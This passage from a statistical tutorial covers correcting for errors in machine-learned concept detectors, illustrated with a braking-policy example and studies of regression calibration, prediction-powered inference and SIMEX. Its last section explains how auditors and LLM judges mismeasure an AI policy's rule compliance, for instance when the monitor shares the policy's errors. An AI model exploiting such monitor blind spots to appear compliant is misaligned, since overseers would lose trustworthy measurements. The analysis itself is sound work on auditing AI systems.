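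Suppose the driver brakes in 90% of frames with a pedestrian and 10% of frames without one. The true logistic weight is 4.39. The ordinary head learns 2.61, and regression calibration raises this to 3.93, which removes most of the bias. If the rates are 55% and 45%, calibration recovers the true weight almost exactly.

*Adjusting for Berkson error in exposure in ordinary and conditional logistic regression* (Oraby, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) avoids the approximation by averaging the likelihood over the possible true exposures. In simulations based on the job histories of 813 Canadians in a study of magnetic fields and brain cancer, this method gave accurate estimates in ordinary logistic regression. None of the methods tested was accurate in conditional logistic regression, which compares people only within groups of similar age, sex and so on.

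Regression calibration can restore a threshold completely, but only under favourable conditions. Distance errors of 5 and 10 metres had moved the driver's 20-metre threshold to 16.7 and 6.7 metres. If the policy reads the expected true distance instead, both thresholds return to 20 metres. This works because the distances and errors are normally distributed and both kinds of mistake count the same. If hitting a pedestrian within 20 metres is ten times as bad as braking, the car should brake when the chance that a pedestrian is within 20 metres is above 10%. The best thresholds on the expected distance are then 26 and 31 metres, so the printed rule again depends on the detector's noise.

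### Differential error

When the detector's errors depend on the correct action, calibration can do more harm than good. In the example of the driver who also brakes at red lights, a perfect pedestrian detector would get a weight of 0.75.

| False alarms | Weight before calibration | Weight after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Mostly at red lights | 0.73 | 1.10 |

For the red-light detector, the uncorrected weight was nearly right only because the extra braking at false alarms offset the attenuation. Calibration removes the attenuation but not the bias from the extra braking, so the corrected weight exceeds 1. As a literal effect this is impossible, because a pedestrian can't raise the probability of braking by more than 1. In a less extreme case, the corrected weight would still be too large, but it would be below 1 and look plausible.

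Both detectors have the same PPV and NPV, so validation labels for pedestrians can't reveal this problem unless the frames also record the driver's action. Adding "red light" to the head's inputs, and calibrating the pedestrian report to account for it, would solve the problem here. The head would then give pedestrians and red lights a weight of 1 each.

### Roads with a different prevalence

Carroll and Ruppert (2002), in a course on measurement error, use "transportability" for the question of whether one data set can supply the error properties for another. Calibrated values transport badly. Suppose engineers collect validation labels on a road where the concept has 20% prevalence, then use the resulting values, 0.027 and 0.692, to train a head on data from a quieter road where it has 2% prevalence. On the quieter road, the braking rate rises by only 0.153 between the detector outputs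 "absent" and "present", while the calibrated input rises by 0.665. The fitted weight is therefore 0.23 instead of 1, and the supposedly corrected head understates how reliably the driver brakes when the concept is present.

If sensitivity and specificity are the same on both roads, a new prevalence is enough to update the values. For prevalences π and π′ on the old and new roads,

new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)].

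After a "present" report, the old odds of a pedestrian are 180 to 80, or 2.25. Multiplying by 0.0204/0.25 gives odds of 0.18, or a probability of 0.16, which is the PPV on the quiet road. The update fails if the detector's performance changes. If its sensitivity falls to 0.7 at night while prevalence stays at 20%, a pedestrian is present after 7.7% of "absent" reports, but the formula would still give 2.7%.

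### Q-learning with repeated measurements

Liu and He (2024), in *Dynamic Treatment Regimes with Replicated Observations Available for Error-prone Covariates*, tested regression calibration in Q-learning, a method from reinforcement learning that estimates the expected outcome of each action if all later decisions are the best ones. Their version uses a linear model for each treatment decision. They had repeated noisy readings of each patient instead of validation labels. Without other inputs, their estimate of the true value is

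X̂ = μ + [σ² / (σ² + τ²/k)] (W̄ − μ),

where W̄ is the average of a patient's k readings, μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the true values, and τ² is the variance of the error, which they estimate from the disagreement between readings of the same patient.

In the main simulation, 2,000 patients went through two rounds of treatment. In each round, the right rule was to treat patients whose true value was below 0.5. Every patient had two readings per round, and a fifth of patients had a third reading. Liu and He then applied the learned rules to 5,000 new patients and repeated the whole process 500 times. The table shows the results for the largest error, which had a standard deviation of 0.9, compared with 1 for the true values. The thresholds are calculated from the average estimates for the second round.

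| Input used for learning | Learned threshold | Both decisions right, true values available later | Both decisions right, noisy readings later |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 0.09 | 76.6% | 63.8% |
| Average of the readings | 0.31 | 87.7% | 71.6% |
| Calibrated value | 0.50 | 96.0% | 71.6% |

Calibration recovered the right threshold. As in the simulations of Spicker and Wallace, the corrected threshold helped only when the new patients' true values were available. When only noisy readings are available, the calibrated value is nearly a rescaled average of them, so it leads to nearly the same decisions as the average itself. The improvement from 63.8% to 71.6% came from having more readings.

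The effect on patients' outcomes was smaller than the published figures suggest. The best possible rule gives an average outcome of about 3.40. For rules applied to true values, Liu and He report 3.11 after learning from one reading, 3.21 after learning from averaged readings and 3.40 after calibration. These appear to be the fitted models' predictions rather than the outcomes patients would get, since the calibrated rule sometimes scores slightly higher than the best possible rule, which is impossible. Outcomes calculated from the learned thresholds are about 3.35, 3.38 and 3.40. The differences are small because most of the wrongly treated patients were close to the threshold and lost little. When the rules are applied to noisy readings instead, the reported outcomes are 3.23 after learning from one reading and 3.30 for both other methods.

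Calibration also made the estimates less certain. When the true value had a cubic effect on the outcome, the calibrated estimate of how treatment benefit depends on that value was still almost unbiased, but its standard error in the second round was 0.49, compared with 0.05 when the true values were known.

Liu and He also analysed the depression trial that Spicker and Wallace had used, but their outcome was a score for how well patients functioned at work and socially. When they used the patients' own symptom scores, a preference for switching drugs and the severity of symptoms both significantly changed the benefit of an SSRI in the second round. No characteristic did so with the clinicians' scores or after calibration, though the intervals after calibration were again wide.

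Repeated measurements are harder to use with a concept detector. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) divides the error of a machine-learned variable into model error, which comes from learning the wrong function, and measurement noise. Running the same detector on neighbouring frames mostly reveals the noise. If low sun hides a pedestrian in five frames in a row, the detector gives the same wrong output each time, so the estimated error variance is zero and the regression calibration formula leaves the wrong value unchanged.

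## Correction from known error rates, validation labels and SIMEX

Regression calibration relies on PPV and NPV, which change with prevalence. Sensitivity and specificity are often more stable, so a correction can start from them instead. If some of the training frames are hand-labelled, engineers can also model the detector's errors directly or measure how far those errors have moved the weights.

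### Inverting the misclassification matrix

The misclassification matrix M lists the chance of each report for each true state. For the pedestrian detector, its columns are (0.9, 0.1) for frames with a pedestrian and (0.1, 0.9) for frames without one. Multiplying M by the true frequencies gives the reported frequencies, so the inverse of M recovers the truth:

reported = M × true, so true = M⁻¹ × reported.

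For a yes-or-no concept this reduces to

true share = (reported share − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The pedestrian detector reports "present" in 26% of frames, so the formula gives (0.26 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.20, which is the true prevalence. To correct a head's weights, engineers can apply the formula separately to frames where the driver braked and frames where the driver drove on. For the driver who also brakes at red lights, with false alarms spread evenly, the 400 braking frames contain 200 "present" reports and the other 600 contain 60.

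- Driver braked: (200 − 0.1 × 400)/0.8 = 200 frames with a pedestrian.
- Driver drove on: (60 − 0.1 × 600)/0.8 = 0 frames with a pedestrian.

So the driver braked in all 200 frames with a pedestrian and in 200 of the 800 frames without one. The corrected weight is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, which is what a perfect detector would give.

With the red-light detector, the two groups contain 245 and 15 "present" reports, and the formula gives 256 and −56 frames with a pedestrian. The resulting weight is 1.10, the same wrong value that regression calibration gave. However, the number of frames can't be negative, so the engineer can tell that one matrix doesn't fit both groups. Using each group's own false-alarm rate (32.5% and 2.5%) gives the correct counts of 200 and 0.

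### When the inverse becomes unstable

The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, so it magnifies any error in the numerator. With 1,000 frames and known error rates, the estimated prevalence has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points for the pedestrian detector. For a detector whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.6, the divisor is 0.2 and the standard error is 7.9 points. A smaller divisor also magnifies the effect of mistakes about the error rates. Overestimating specificity by 0.02 raises the estimated prevalence from 20% to 22% for the pedestrian detector, but to 27% for the less accurate one. When the divisor is zero, the detector outputs "present" equally often with and without a pedestrian, and M has no inverse.

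With several concepts, the magnification from each one multiplies. Ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 combinations. If each detector is as good as the pedestrian detector and their errors are independent, inverting the full matrix can magnify noise in the frequencies of these combinations ninefold.

The same division appears when engineers build the correction into the fitting of a head. Yi, Yan and colleagues (2018), in *Parametric Regression Analysis with Covariate Misclassification in Main Study/Validation Study Designs*, compare several such methods. One of them, the corrected score, starts from a frame's contribution to the fitting equations, which is S(1) if the concept is present and S(0) if it is absent. It replaces the unknown contribution with

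[(W − 1 + specificity) × S(1) + (sensitivity − W) × S(0)] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Averaged over the detector's errors, this equals the true concept's contribution. For the pedestrian detector, each "present" report counts as 1.125 frames with a pedestrian and −0.125 frames without one. For the detector with sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, it counts as 3 frames with and −2 without, and these large opposing numbers add a lot of noise. In one logistic regression that Yi and colleagues examined, where the concept had a strong effect, the corrected score at 0.6 needed more than six times as many cases as a likelihood method to reach the same precision. At 0.8, it needed about 1.4 times as many.

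A corrected estimate can be unstable even when the divisor is well above zero. Yi and colleagues also studied red meat and bowel cancer in 49,980 men, with a questionnaire as the error-prone measurement. Its sensitivity was 0.84 and its specificity 0.85, but 93% of the men ate more than two servings a week and only 127 had validation data. Ignoring the errors gave an odds ratio of 1.31 (95% interval 1.01 to 1.71), while a likelihood correction gave 2.76 (0.51 to 14.81). Corrections can also be unstable when a concept is rare. On the road with 2% prevalence, overestimating the pedestrian detector's specificity by 0.01 raises the estimated prevalence to 3.2%.

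One way to limit the instability is to rule out implausible error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), which studies language models that grade other models' answers, fits the error rates by maximum likelihood within bounds set in advance.

### Modelling the action, the concept and the report together

A likelihood correction looks for the parameters that make the observed data most probable. TeBlunthuis and colleagues adapt a standard version to automated classifiers. It combines three models, where Z again stands for the head's other inputs:

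- the outcome model, P(A | C, Z), which is the head itself;
- the error model, P(W | C, A, Z), which describes the detector; and
- the exposure model, P(C | Z), which gives the prevalence.

A frame with a validation label contributes the product of the three. For a frame without one, C is unknown, so the method adds up the product over both possible values:

P(A, W | Z) = Σ P(A | c, Z) × P(W | c, A, Z) × P(c | Z), summed over c = 0 and 1.

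Suppose the driver who also stops at red lights braked after an "absent" report. If there was a pedestrian, the product is 1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. If there was no pedestrian, it is 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.18. The sum, 0.20, matches the 200 such frames in every thousand. The computer adjusts all the parameters at once until the predicted frequencies fit the unlabelled frames and the products fit the labelled ones.

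The error model can include the action A, so it can represent the red-light detector. The correction then gives the pedestrian concept a weight of 0.75 instead of 1.10. This requires validation frames that also record the action. A random sample of 200 such frames should have about 13 false alarms in the 40 frames with a red light and no pedestrian, and about 3 in the 120 frames of open road. TeBlunthuis and colleagues recommend testing for such differences before choosing a correction.

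Likelihood methods can fail numerically when the detector is poor. Yi and colleagues simulated data sets of 1,000 cases, each with a separate validation sample of 100. The likelihood fit failed to converge in 2% of the data sets when sensitivity and specificity were both 0.8, and in 45% when both were 0.6. They preferred a related method that replaces each case's unknown contribution with its average given the report and the outcome. This method gives the same estimates as the likelihood when the error rates are known, and it failed in 26% of the data sets when sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6.

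### Which corrections handled systematic errors

TeBlunthuis and colleagues compared their likelihood method with three alternatives. Moment-based calibration is a form of regression calibration that also uses the estimate from the labelled cases alone. Multiple imputation randomly fills in the missing true values many times, based on the other variables, and averages the results. Pseudo-likelihood treats summary figures such as PPV and NPV as known instead of estimating an error model.

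The simulated data sets had 1,000 to 10,000 cases, of which 100 to 400 had human labels. The classifiers were right 72% to 74% of the time. Each classifier measured either a yes-or-no input or outcome, and its errors were either random or systematic, meaning related to another variable in the regression. The table shows which methods approached the true weight.

| Method | Input, random errors | Input, systematic errors | Outcome, random errors | Outcome, systematic errors |
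|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Multiple imputation | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Moment-based calibration | Yes | No | Not designed for it | Not designed for it |
| Pseudo-likelihood | No | No | Almost | No |

When the outcome had random errors, multiple imputation stayed biased in the simulation however many labels it had, although the paper's summary says it can handle such errors. It also used the unlabelled cases less efficiently. Fitting the regression to the human labels alone was unbiased throughout, though less precise. When the errors in the outcome were systematic, the likelihood method did much better only in large data sets.

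These simulations favoured the likelihood method because its models were mostly correct. When TeBlunthuis and colleagues left a relevant variable out of the error model, the weight of the misclassified input stayed close to the truth, but the weight of the accurately measured input was clearly biased. When the outcome had a skewed distribution that the model didn't allow for, moment-based calibration was more robust to random errors than the likelihood method, which became biased when errors were systematic. A concept detector's errors may depend on lighting, weather and distance in complicated ways, so a simple error model could easily omit something important.

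### Small errors in large data sets

Many engineers would expect a very accurate detector to need no correction. Battaglia and colleagues show that this depends on the number of cases as well as the error rate. For yes-or-no labels, the key quantity is

κ = √n × (share of all cases that are false alarms).

If false alarms make up 0.1% of cases, κ is 0.03 in a data set of 1,000 and 1 in a data set of a million. When κ is close to zero, the bias is small compared with the random scatter in the weights. When κ is larger, the ordinary confidence intervals have about the right width but the wrong centre. Battaglia and colleagues therefore think the usual concern about generated variables, that standard errors are too small, is the wrong one.

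They propose two remedies. The first estimates the false-alarm share from a validation sample and subtracts the resulting bias. It remains valid when the unlabelled data vastly outnumber the labels, whereas a regression-calibration approach gave intervals that were too narrow in their simulations of that situation. The second fits the labels and the regression together by maximum likelihood. They applied the first to online job advertisements, where a language model had marked which jobs allowed remote work, and estimated the wage difference between these jobs and others in each occupation. Although the model was highly accurate, most of the uncorrected estimates lay outside the corrected confidence intervals.

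The bias formula is an approximation for rare errors, so it suits that classifier better than the pedestrian detector, whose false alarms make up 8% of frames. It also assumes that the errors are unrelated to the outcome and to the other inputs, so it doesn't apply to the red-light detector.

### Correcting many machine labels with a few human ones

Suppose engineers have human labels for 200 frames, along with the driver's actions, and detector reports for many thousands more. They could fit the head to the reports in the large set, then measure the bias by fitting it twice to the 200 frames, once to the true concepts and once to the reports. Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, call this "predict-then-debias":

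corrected weight = weight from reports (large set) + [weight from true concepts − weight from reports] (labelled frames).

Ignoring sampling noise, this gives 0.73 + (0.75 − 0.73) = 0.75 with the red-light detector and 0.50 + (0.75 − 0.50) = 0.75 with evenly spread false alarms. The term in parentheses measures the bias regardless of its cause, so the method needs no model of the errors.

The approach belongs to a family called prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. Most of this work deals with predicted outcomes, whereas a concept detector predicts inputs. The best-known version, PPI++, corrects the training loss instead of the weights. Kluger and colleagues point out that with predicted inputs the corrected loss may not be convex, and then the guarantees no longer hold. *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered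 Inference* (2026) also recommends correcting the estimates, partly because ordinary statistical software can do it.

The labelled frames alone already give an unbiased weight, so the benefit of adding the reports is precision. If a share π of all frames has labels, the best-tuned version of the method has

variance / variance from labelled frames alone = 1 − (1 − π)ρ².

Here ρ is the correlation between each frame's influence on the weight fitted to true concepts and its influence on the weight fitted to the detector's reports. For the driver who brakes for pedestrians and red lights, ρ² is only 0.11, so the reports help about as much as 25 extra labelled frames. For an erratic driver who brakes in 55% of frames with a pedestrian and 45% of those without, ρ² is 0.53, and the reports help more than doubling the number of labels would.

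Kluger and colleagues tested the method by estimating how house prices depend on income, road density and nighttime brightness. Road density and brightness were predicted from satellite images, and 1,500 of the 40,000 places also had accurate measurements. Estimates from the uncorrected predictions consistently overstated the effect of brightness. The corrected estimates were approximately unbiased and varied less than estimates from the 1,500 places alone.

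The labelled frames used for the correction must meet two conditions. First, they must not come from the detector's own training data. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that the errors then look too small and the confidence intervals become too narrow. Second, they must be a random sample, or at least a sample in which every frame had a known, nonzero chance of selection. The labels that LICORICE collects meet neither condition, because they train the detector and come from the frames on which trial detectors disagree most. An engineer would need a separate random sample for the correction.

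Prediction-powered methods are also an alternative to the matrix method for estimating how common something is. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the basic prediction-powered estimate has a smaller variance than the matrix estimate when both use the same labels. With 200 labelled frames and unlimited reports from the pedestrian detector, their formulas give standard errors of 2.7 percentage points for the matrix estimate and 2.2 for the prediction-powered one. Tuning the weight given to the reports reduces the latter to 1.9, compared with 2.8 for the labels alone. For the detector with sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, the matrix estimate has a standard error of 17 points, while the tuned estimate stays at 2.8 because tuning gives the reports very little weight.

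Later work tries to use the predictions more effectively. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) calibrates the predictions first. Chen, Bai and Zhu (2026), in *Covariance-Calibrated Prediction-Powered Inference*, reweight the correction to improve results in finite samples, but find that the gains can reverse as prediction error grows. *Bias-Aware External-Model-Assisted Inference in High-Dimensional Regression* (2026) identifies a case where predicted outcomes add nothing to a linear regression, which occurs when the predictor is linear in the same inputs. Fitting its predictions then returns the same weights in both samples, so the correction cancels.

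If no labels are available, *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes using several imperfect measurements of the same concept. Errors that the detectors share, such as those caused by low sun, would presumably be hard to identify this way.

### SIMEX

Cook and Stefanski proposed SIMEX, short for simulation-extrapolation, in 1994. It requires only the size of the measurement error. The method adds more error on purpose, measures how the weight changes, and extends the trend back to zero error.

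1. Estimate the variance of the error in the reports, σ².
2. Choose some multiples λ, such as 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. For each one, add random noise with variance λσ² to the reports and refit the head. Repeat this, say, 100 times and average the weights.
3. Fit a curve to the average weights as a function of λ, including the original weight at λ = 0.
4. Extend the curve to λ = −1. The total error variance is (1 + λ)σ², so it would be zero there.

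Take a concept score with a true weight of 1 and a reliability of 0.7.

| Extra error (λ) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted weight | 0.700 | 0.609 | 0.538 | 0.483 | 0.438 |

At λ = −1, a straight line fitted to these points gives 0.81, a quadratic gives 0.92, and the correct curve, 1/(1.43 + 0.43λ), gives exactly 1. All three pass close to the five points, so the choice between them depends mostly on theory. The correct curve is known for a linear head with one noisy concept, but in that case the coefficient can also be corrected directly.

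SIMEX also reduces false weights. In the earlier example with two correlated concepts, the irrelevant one received a weight of 0.24 and the noisy cause 0.60. Quadratic extrapolation changes these to 0.09 and 0.84, closer to the true values of 0 and 1.

### SIMEX for yes-or-no concepts

*A general method for dealing with misclassification in regression* (Küchenhoff, Mwalili and Lesaffre, 2006) introduces MC-SIMEX, a version of SIMEX that flips labels at random, because adding noise to a label of 0 or 1 doesn't produce another label. If the original reports have the misclassification matrix M, and the program flips them according to M^λ, the result has the matrix M^(1+λ). At λ = −1, that matrix is M⁰, which describes a perfect detector.

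Raising M to a power λ raises each of its eigenvalues to that power. For the pedestrian detector, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.8. At λ = 0.5, the second becomes √0.8, or 0.894, so the extra flip rate is (1 − 0.894)/2, or about 5%. At λ = 1, it is 10%.

For the driver who brakes only for pedestrians, the fitted weight falls from 0.67 with the original reports to 0.56, 0.48, 0.42 and 0.36 as λ rises to 2. Extrapolating to zero error gives 0.91 with a quadratic and 0.89 with an exponential curve, compared with a true weight of 1. Because the added flips are random, the method assumes that the detector's own errors are random too. With the red-light detector, the quadratic gives 1.01, but the true weight is 0.75.

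Küchenhoff, Lederer and Lesaffre (2006), in *Asymptotic Variance Estimation for the Misclassification SIMEX*, ran simulations with 1,000 cases, a true logistic weight of 1 and a yes-or-no outcome that was often mislabelled. Without correction, the average weight for a yes-or-no input was about 0.57. SIMEX raised it to between 0.85 and 0.90 with a quadratic curve, and to between 0.89 and 0.97 with an exponential one. Correction also raised the standard error from 0.13 to between 0.21 and 0.27. Treating an estimated misclassification matrix as exact made the reported uncertainty too small.

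### Can SIMEX correct any learner?

TeBlunthuis and colleagues argue that SIMEX "seems unnecessary" for classifiers when human labels are available, because a likelihood is easy to write down. A likelihood also avoids guessing the shape of SIMEX's extrapolation curve. But it requires an explicit probability model of the actions, which many learners lack, while SIMEX needs only a program that can refit the head. Spicker's thesis, *Generalizations to Corrections of Measurement Error Effects for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, applies SIMEX to learned decision rules for sequences of medical treatments and develops a version that doesn't assume normally distributed errors.

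Predict-then-debias weakens the case for SIMEX because it also needs only refitting, and it handles systematic errors. SIMEX still has an advantage when engineers know the error rates from elsewhere but have no labelled frames with recorded actions.

Whether SIMEX works on a tree depends on which part of the tree the errors change. For the driver who brakes at 20 metres, a distance error of 5 metres gave a learned threshold of 16.7 metres. Adding more error lowers the threshold to 15.0, 13.3, 11.7 and 10.0 metres. These values lie on a straight line, and extending it to λ = −1 gives exactly the true threshold of 20 metres. SIMEX is therefore well suited to correcting a threshold that moves smoothly as error is added.

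However, SIMEX can miss a change in which concept the best rule uses. In the earlier example, the best rule switches from "act if C₂" to "act if C₁" when the C₁ detector reaches 85% accuracy. If the detector is 80% accurate, every refit with added error gives "act if C₂", and so does any sensible extrapolation to zero error. SIMEX cannot simulate the higher accuracies where the switch occurs because it only adds error.

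Extrapolation also fails when the tree switches concepts within the simulated range of λ. If the C₁ detector is 90% accurate, the tree uses C₁ at λ = 0 and 0.5 and C₂ at λ = 1, 1.5 and 2. With "uses C₁" coded as 1 and "doesn't" as 0, the values are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. A quadratic fitted to them gives 2.6 at λ = −1, which doesn't correspond to either choice. Predict-then-debias has a similar problem, because adding and subtracting trees with different splits doesn't produce a tree.

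The closest experimental evidence comes from Intemann and Pigeot (2023), *Correcting for bias due to categorisation based on cluster analysis*, which simulated studies that sort people into dietary patterns by cluster analysis and then relate the patterns to health. Like a tree, a cluster analysis divides continuous measurements into groups with sharp boundaries. Corrections based on regression calibration and multiple imputation did better than both SIMEX and no correction, and multiple imputation was best in most scenarios. Their SIMEX kept the cluster boundaries learned from the original noisy data when it added error, so the results don't show what happens when the boundaries themselves jump. They explain that dividing a noisy continuous measurement into categories makes its error differential, even if the original error wasn't, and that multiple imputation may have done well because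 it can take the outcome into account. The same applies to a detector that turns a noisy distance into "near" or "far".

SIMEX is even harder to apply to policies trained by trial and error. Four levels of extra error with 100 repetitions each would require 400 training runs. Policies trained with more error may also visit different situations, so the curve would mix the effect of those situations with the effect of the errors. The extrapolated weights would also describe a policy that nobody has trained or driven. For trees and policies trained by trial and error, SIMEX is therefore more useful as a stress test. If a little extra error changes the rule, the rule probably depends on the detector's accuracy. A rule that doesn't change may still depend on it, as the tree that always chose C₂ shows.

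### What each correction needs and costs

The table compares the corrections for a linear head with one concept, using large-sample formulas. The calculations assume 200 randomly chosen labelled frames, unlimited frames that have reports but no labels, and evenly spread false alarms. The predictable driver brakes for every pedestrian and red light, so the true weight is 0.75. The erratic driver has a true weight of 0.10.

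For the predictable driver, 200 labelled frames alone give a more precise weight than matrix inversion or regression calibration, which don't use the actions in those frames. For the erratic driver, both methods are more precise than the labelled frames alone. Assuming that the erratic driver's actions are unrelated to detector errors also reduces the likelihood method's standard error from 0.060 to 0.010, which would otherwise require 36 times as many labels. With the red-light detector, the same assumption would produce a precise but wrong estimate. MC-SIMEX has low standard errors partly because its correction is incomplete.

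| Method | Needs | Assumes | Standard error, predictable driver | Standard error, erratic driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled frames only | Labels and actions | Random sample | 0.034 | 0.088 |
| Matrix inversion | Sensitivity and specificity | Errors unrelated to the action | 0.090 | 0.012 |
| Regression calibration | Labels | Errors unrelated to the action; same prevalence | 0.074 | 0.010 |
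| Likelihood, simple error model | Labels and actions | Errors unrelated to the action; correct models | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Likelihood, error model with actions | Labels and actions | Correct models | 0.013 | 0.060 |
| Multiple imputation | Labels and actions | Correct model of the missing concepts | Above likelihood in simulations | Above likelihood in simulations |
| Predict-then-debias | Labels and actions | Known chance of labelling each frame | 0.032 | 0.060 |
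| MC-SIMEX, quadratic curve | Sensitivity and specificity; hundreds of refits | Errors unrelated to the action; correct curve | 0.042, with a bias of −0.06 | 0.006, with a bias of −0.01 |

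## What an overseer can conclude

An overseer usually has questions that can't be answered from a corrected weight, such as how often the policy breaks a rule or whether it treats two groups of people alike. Nobody can watch every drive, so auditors tend to use a detector for these questions too, and its errors end up in the findings.

### How often something happens

Suppose an auditor runs a detector over complete recorded drives to find those in which the car came too close to a pedestrian. The detector has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 and flags 12% of the drives. The Rogan-Gladen formula, published in 1978 and used earlier to recover the prevalence from the pedestrian detector's reports, also corrects this figure. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the flagged rate and dividing by sensitivity + specificity − 1 gives (0.12 − 0.10)/0.80, or a true rate of 2.5%. A car that never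 came too close to anyone would still have 10% of its drives flagged, and fewer than a fifth of the flags in this audit are correct. Reporting the raw 12% would follow common practice. Of the 48 studies that TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed, 90% reported simple statistics such as proportions, but only 19% explicitly reported that their classifier mislabelled some texts.

The corrected rate is much less certain than the raw one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give its approximate variance:

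[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

p is the flagged rate among n episodes, θ the corrected rate, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity. The auditor has estimated q₁ from m₁ human-checked violations and q₀ from m₀ human-checked harmless episodes. With 200 randomly chosen validation episodes and unlimited flagged ones, the standard error is 2.7 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 0 to about 8%. Without correction, 10,000 episodes would give an interval from 11.4% to 12.6%, which is narrow and far from the true rate, much like the uncorrected intervals for regression weights that Battaglia and colleagues describe.

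Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the specificity. If it were 0.88 instead of 0.90, the corrected rate would be 0, and if it were 0.92, the rate would be 4.9%. Most validation labels should therefore go to harmless episodes. Splitting the 200 labels evenly between violations and harmless episodes would raise the standard error to 3.7 points. Lee and colleagues propose labelling a small pilot sample, then choosing the split from the flagged rate and the ratio of the two error rates. Here their rule gives about seven harmless episodes per violation, while the best ratio is 39 to 1. The rule differs from the best ratio because it assumes a nearly perfect detector, but following it adds only 0.1 points to the standard error.

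When violations are rare, the auditor may do better without the correction. Counting the violations in the 200 human-checked episodes gives a standard error of 1.1 points, and adding the detector's flags through a prediction-powered estimate lowers it only to 1.0. To estimate the rate to within one point, the auditor needs about 940 labels with direct counting and about 5,400 with the Rogan-Gladen formula. Lee and colleagues derive the conditions under which the corrected estimate is more precise. For a detector with sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, the true rate must be between 17% and 83%, and serious violations are usually much rarer than that.

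### Language models as judges

Developers of language models now often use another language model to grade the answers, which makes the grader a detector of correct or harmful answers. Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs. Lee and colleagues measured its sensitivity and specificity on a random tenth of the human votes, corrected its verdicts on the remaining pairs, and repeated this with 100 random splits.

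For all six models, the correction brought the average error in the estimated win rate close to zero. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of the splits, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality. None of the seven judges examined was accurate enough on this benchmark to make the corrected estimate more precise than an estimate from the human votes alone. Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges, and GPT-4.1-mini was already accurate enough on an easier benchmark, so newer judges may well be accurate enough on both.

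The case for the Rogan-Gladen formula is strongest when the validation data contain a different share of violations than the audited episodes. Auditors often collect extra violations to learn how the detector errs on them. Suppose 20% of the validation episodes contain a violation, the true rate in the audited episodes is still 2.5%, and the detector has the same sensitivity and specificity in both.

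| Estimate | What must be the same in both sets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged rate, uncorrected | – | 12% |
| Rate in the validation set | Rate of violations | 20% |
| Flagged rate × PPV + unflagged rate × (1 − NPV) | PPV and NPV | 10.7% |
| Basic prediction-powered estimate | Average error | 6% |
| Rogan-Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 2.5% |

This qualifies Chen and colleagues' finding that prediction-powered estimates have the smaller variance. That finding holds when the validation episodes are a random sample of the audited episodes, but a precise estimate of 6% is little use if the true value is 2.5%.

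*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how much an audit can disclose in a few lines. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 validation pairs, it correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others. The study calculated intervals by resampling the 82 papers 10,000 times, randomly varying the sensitivity and specificity each time to reflect the small validation set, and applying the Rogan-Gladen formula. Resampling whole papers matters because pairs from one paper resemble each other, as frames from one drive do. The study states its main assumption, that the error rates are constant across all 65,704 pairs.

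### Compliance

Suppose the rule is "brake for every pedestrian" and the policy brakes exactly when its detector reports one. In 1,000 frames, the car brakes for 180 of the 200 pedestrians, so its true compliance is 90%. An auditor who doesn't know which frames actually contain pedestrians selects those in which some detector reports one and counts how often the car braked.

With the policy's own detector, the car's measured compliance with the rule is 100%. The car breaks the rule only when this detector misses a pedestrian, and those frames are not counted. Measured compliance would still be 100% if the detector missed half the pedestrians.

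Suppose the auditor uses another detector that is equally accurate but makes its errors independently. The auditor's detector reports a pedestrian in 260 frames. A pedestrian is present in 180 of them, and the car braked in 162 of those. The other 80 are false alarms, and the car braked in 8 of them because its own detector also raised a false alarm. The reported compliance is 170/260, or 65%. Of the 90 apparent violations, only 18 are frames where the car's detector missed a pedestrian, and in the other 72 there was no pedestrian and the car correctly drove on.

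The auditor can correct this figure by applying the Rogan-Gladen formula separately to the frames where the car braked and the frames where it didn't:

- Braked: (170 − 0.1 × 260)/0.8 = 180 frames with a pedestrian.
- Drove on: (90 − 0.1 × 740)/0.8 = 20 frames with a pedestrian.

This gives 180/200, the true 90%. But the calculation assumes that the auditor's errors are unrelated to the car's actions. A detector that shares errors with the policy breaks this assumption, because the policy's errors determine when the car brakes. The table shows what happens as the auditor's detector repeats more of the policy's mistakes while its overall sensitivity and specificity stay at 0.9.

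| Share of the policy's detector errors that the auditor's detector repeats | Reported compliance | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 65% | 90% |
| 20% | 69% | 96% |
| 50% | 81% | 115% |
| 100% (same detector) | 100% | 146% |

An overseer who sees a result above 100% at least knows that something is wrong. The 96% is more troublesome because it looks plausible even though it leaves out more than half of the missed pedestrians. Two detectors from different companies could easily share this many errors if both learned from similar images or both perform poorly in low sun.

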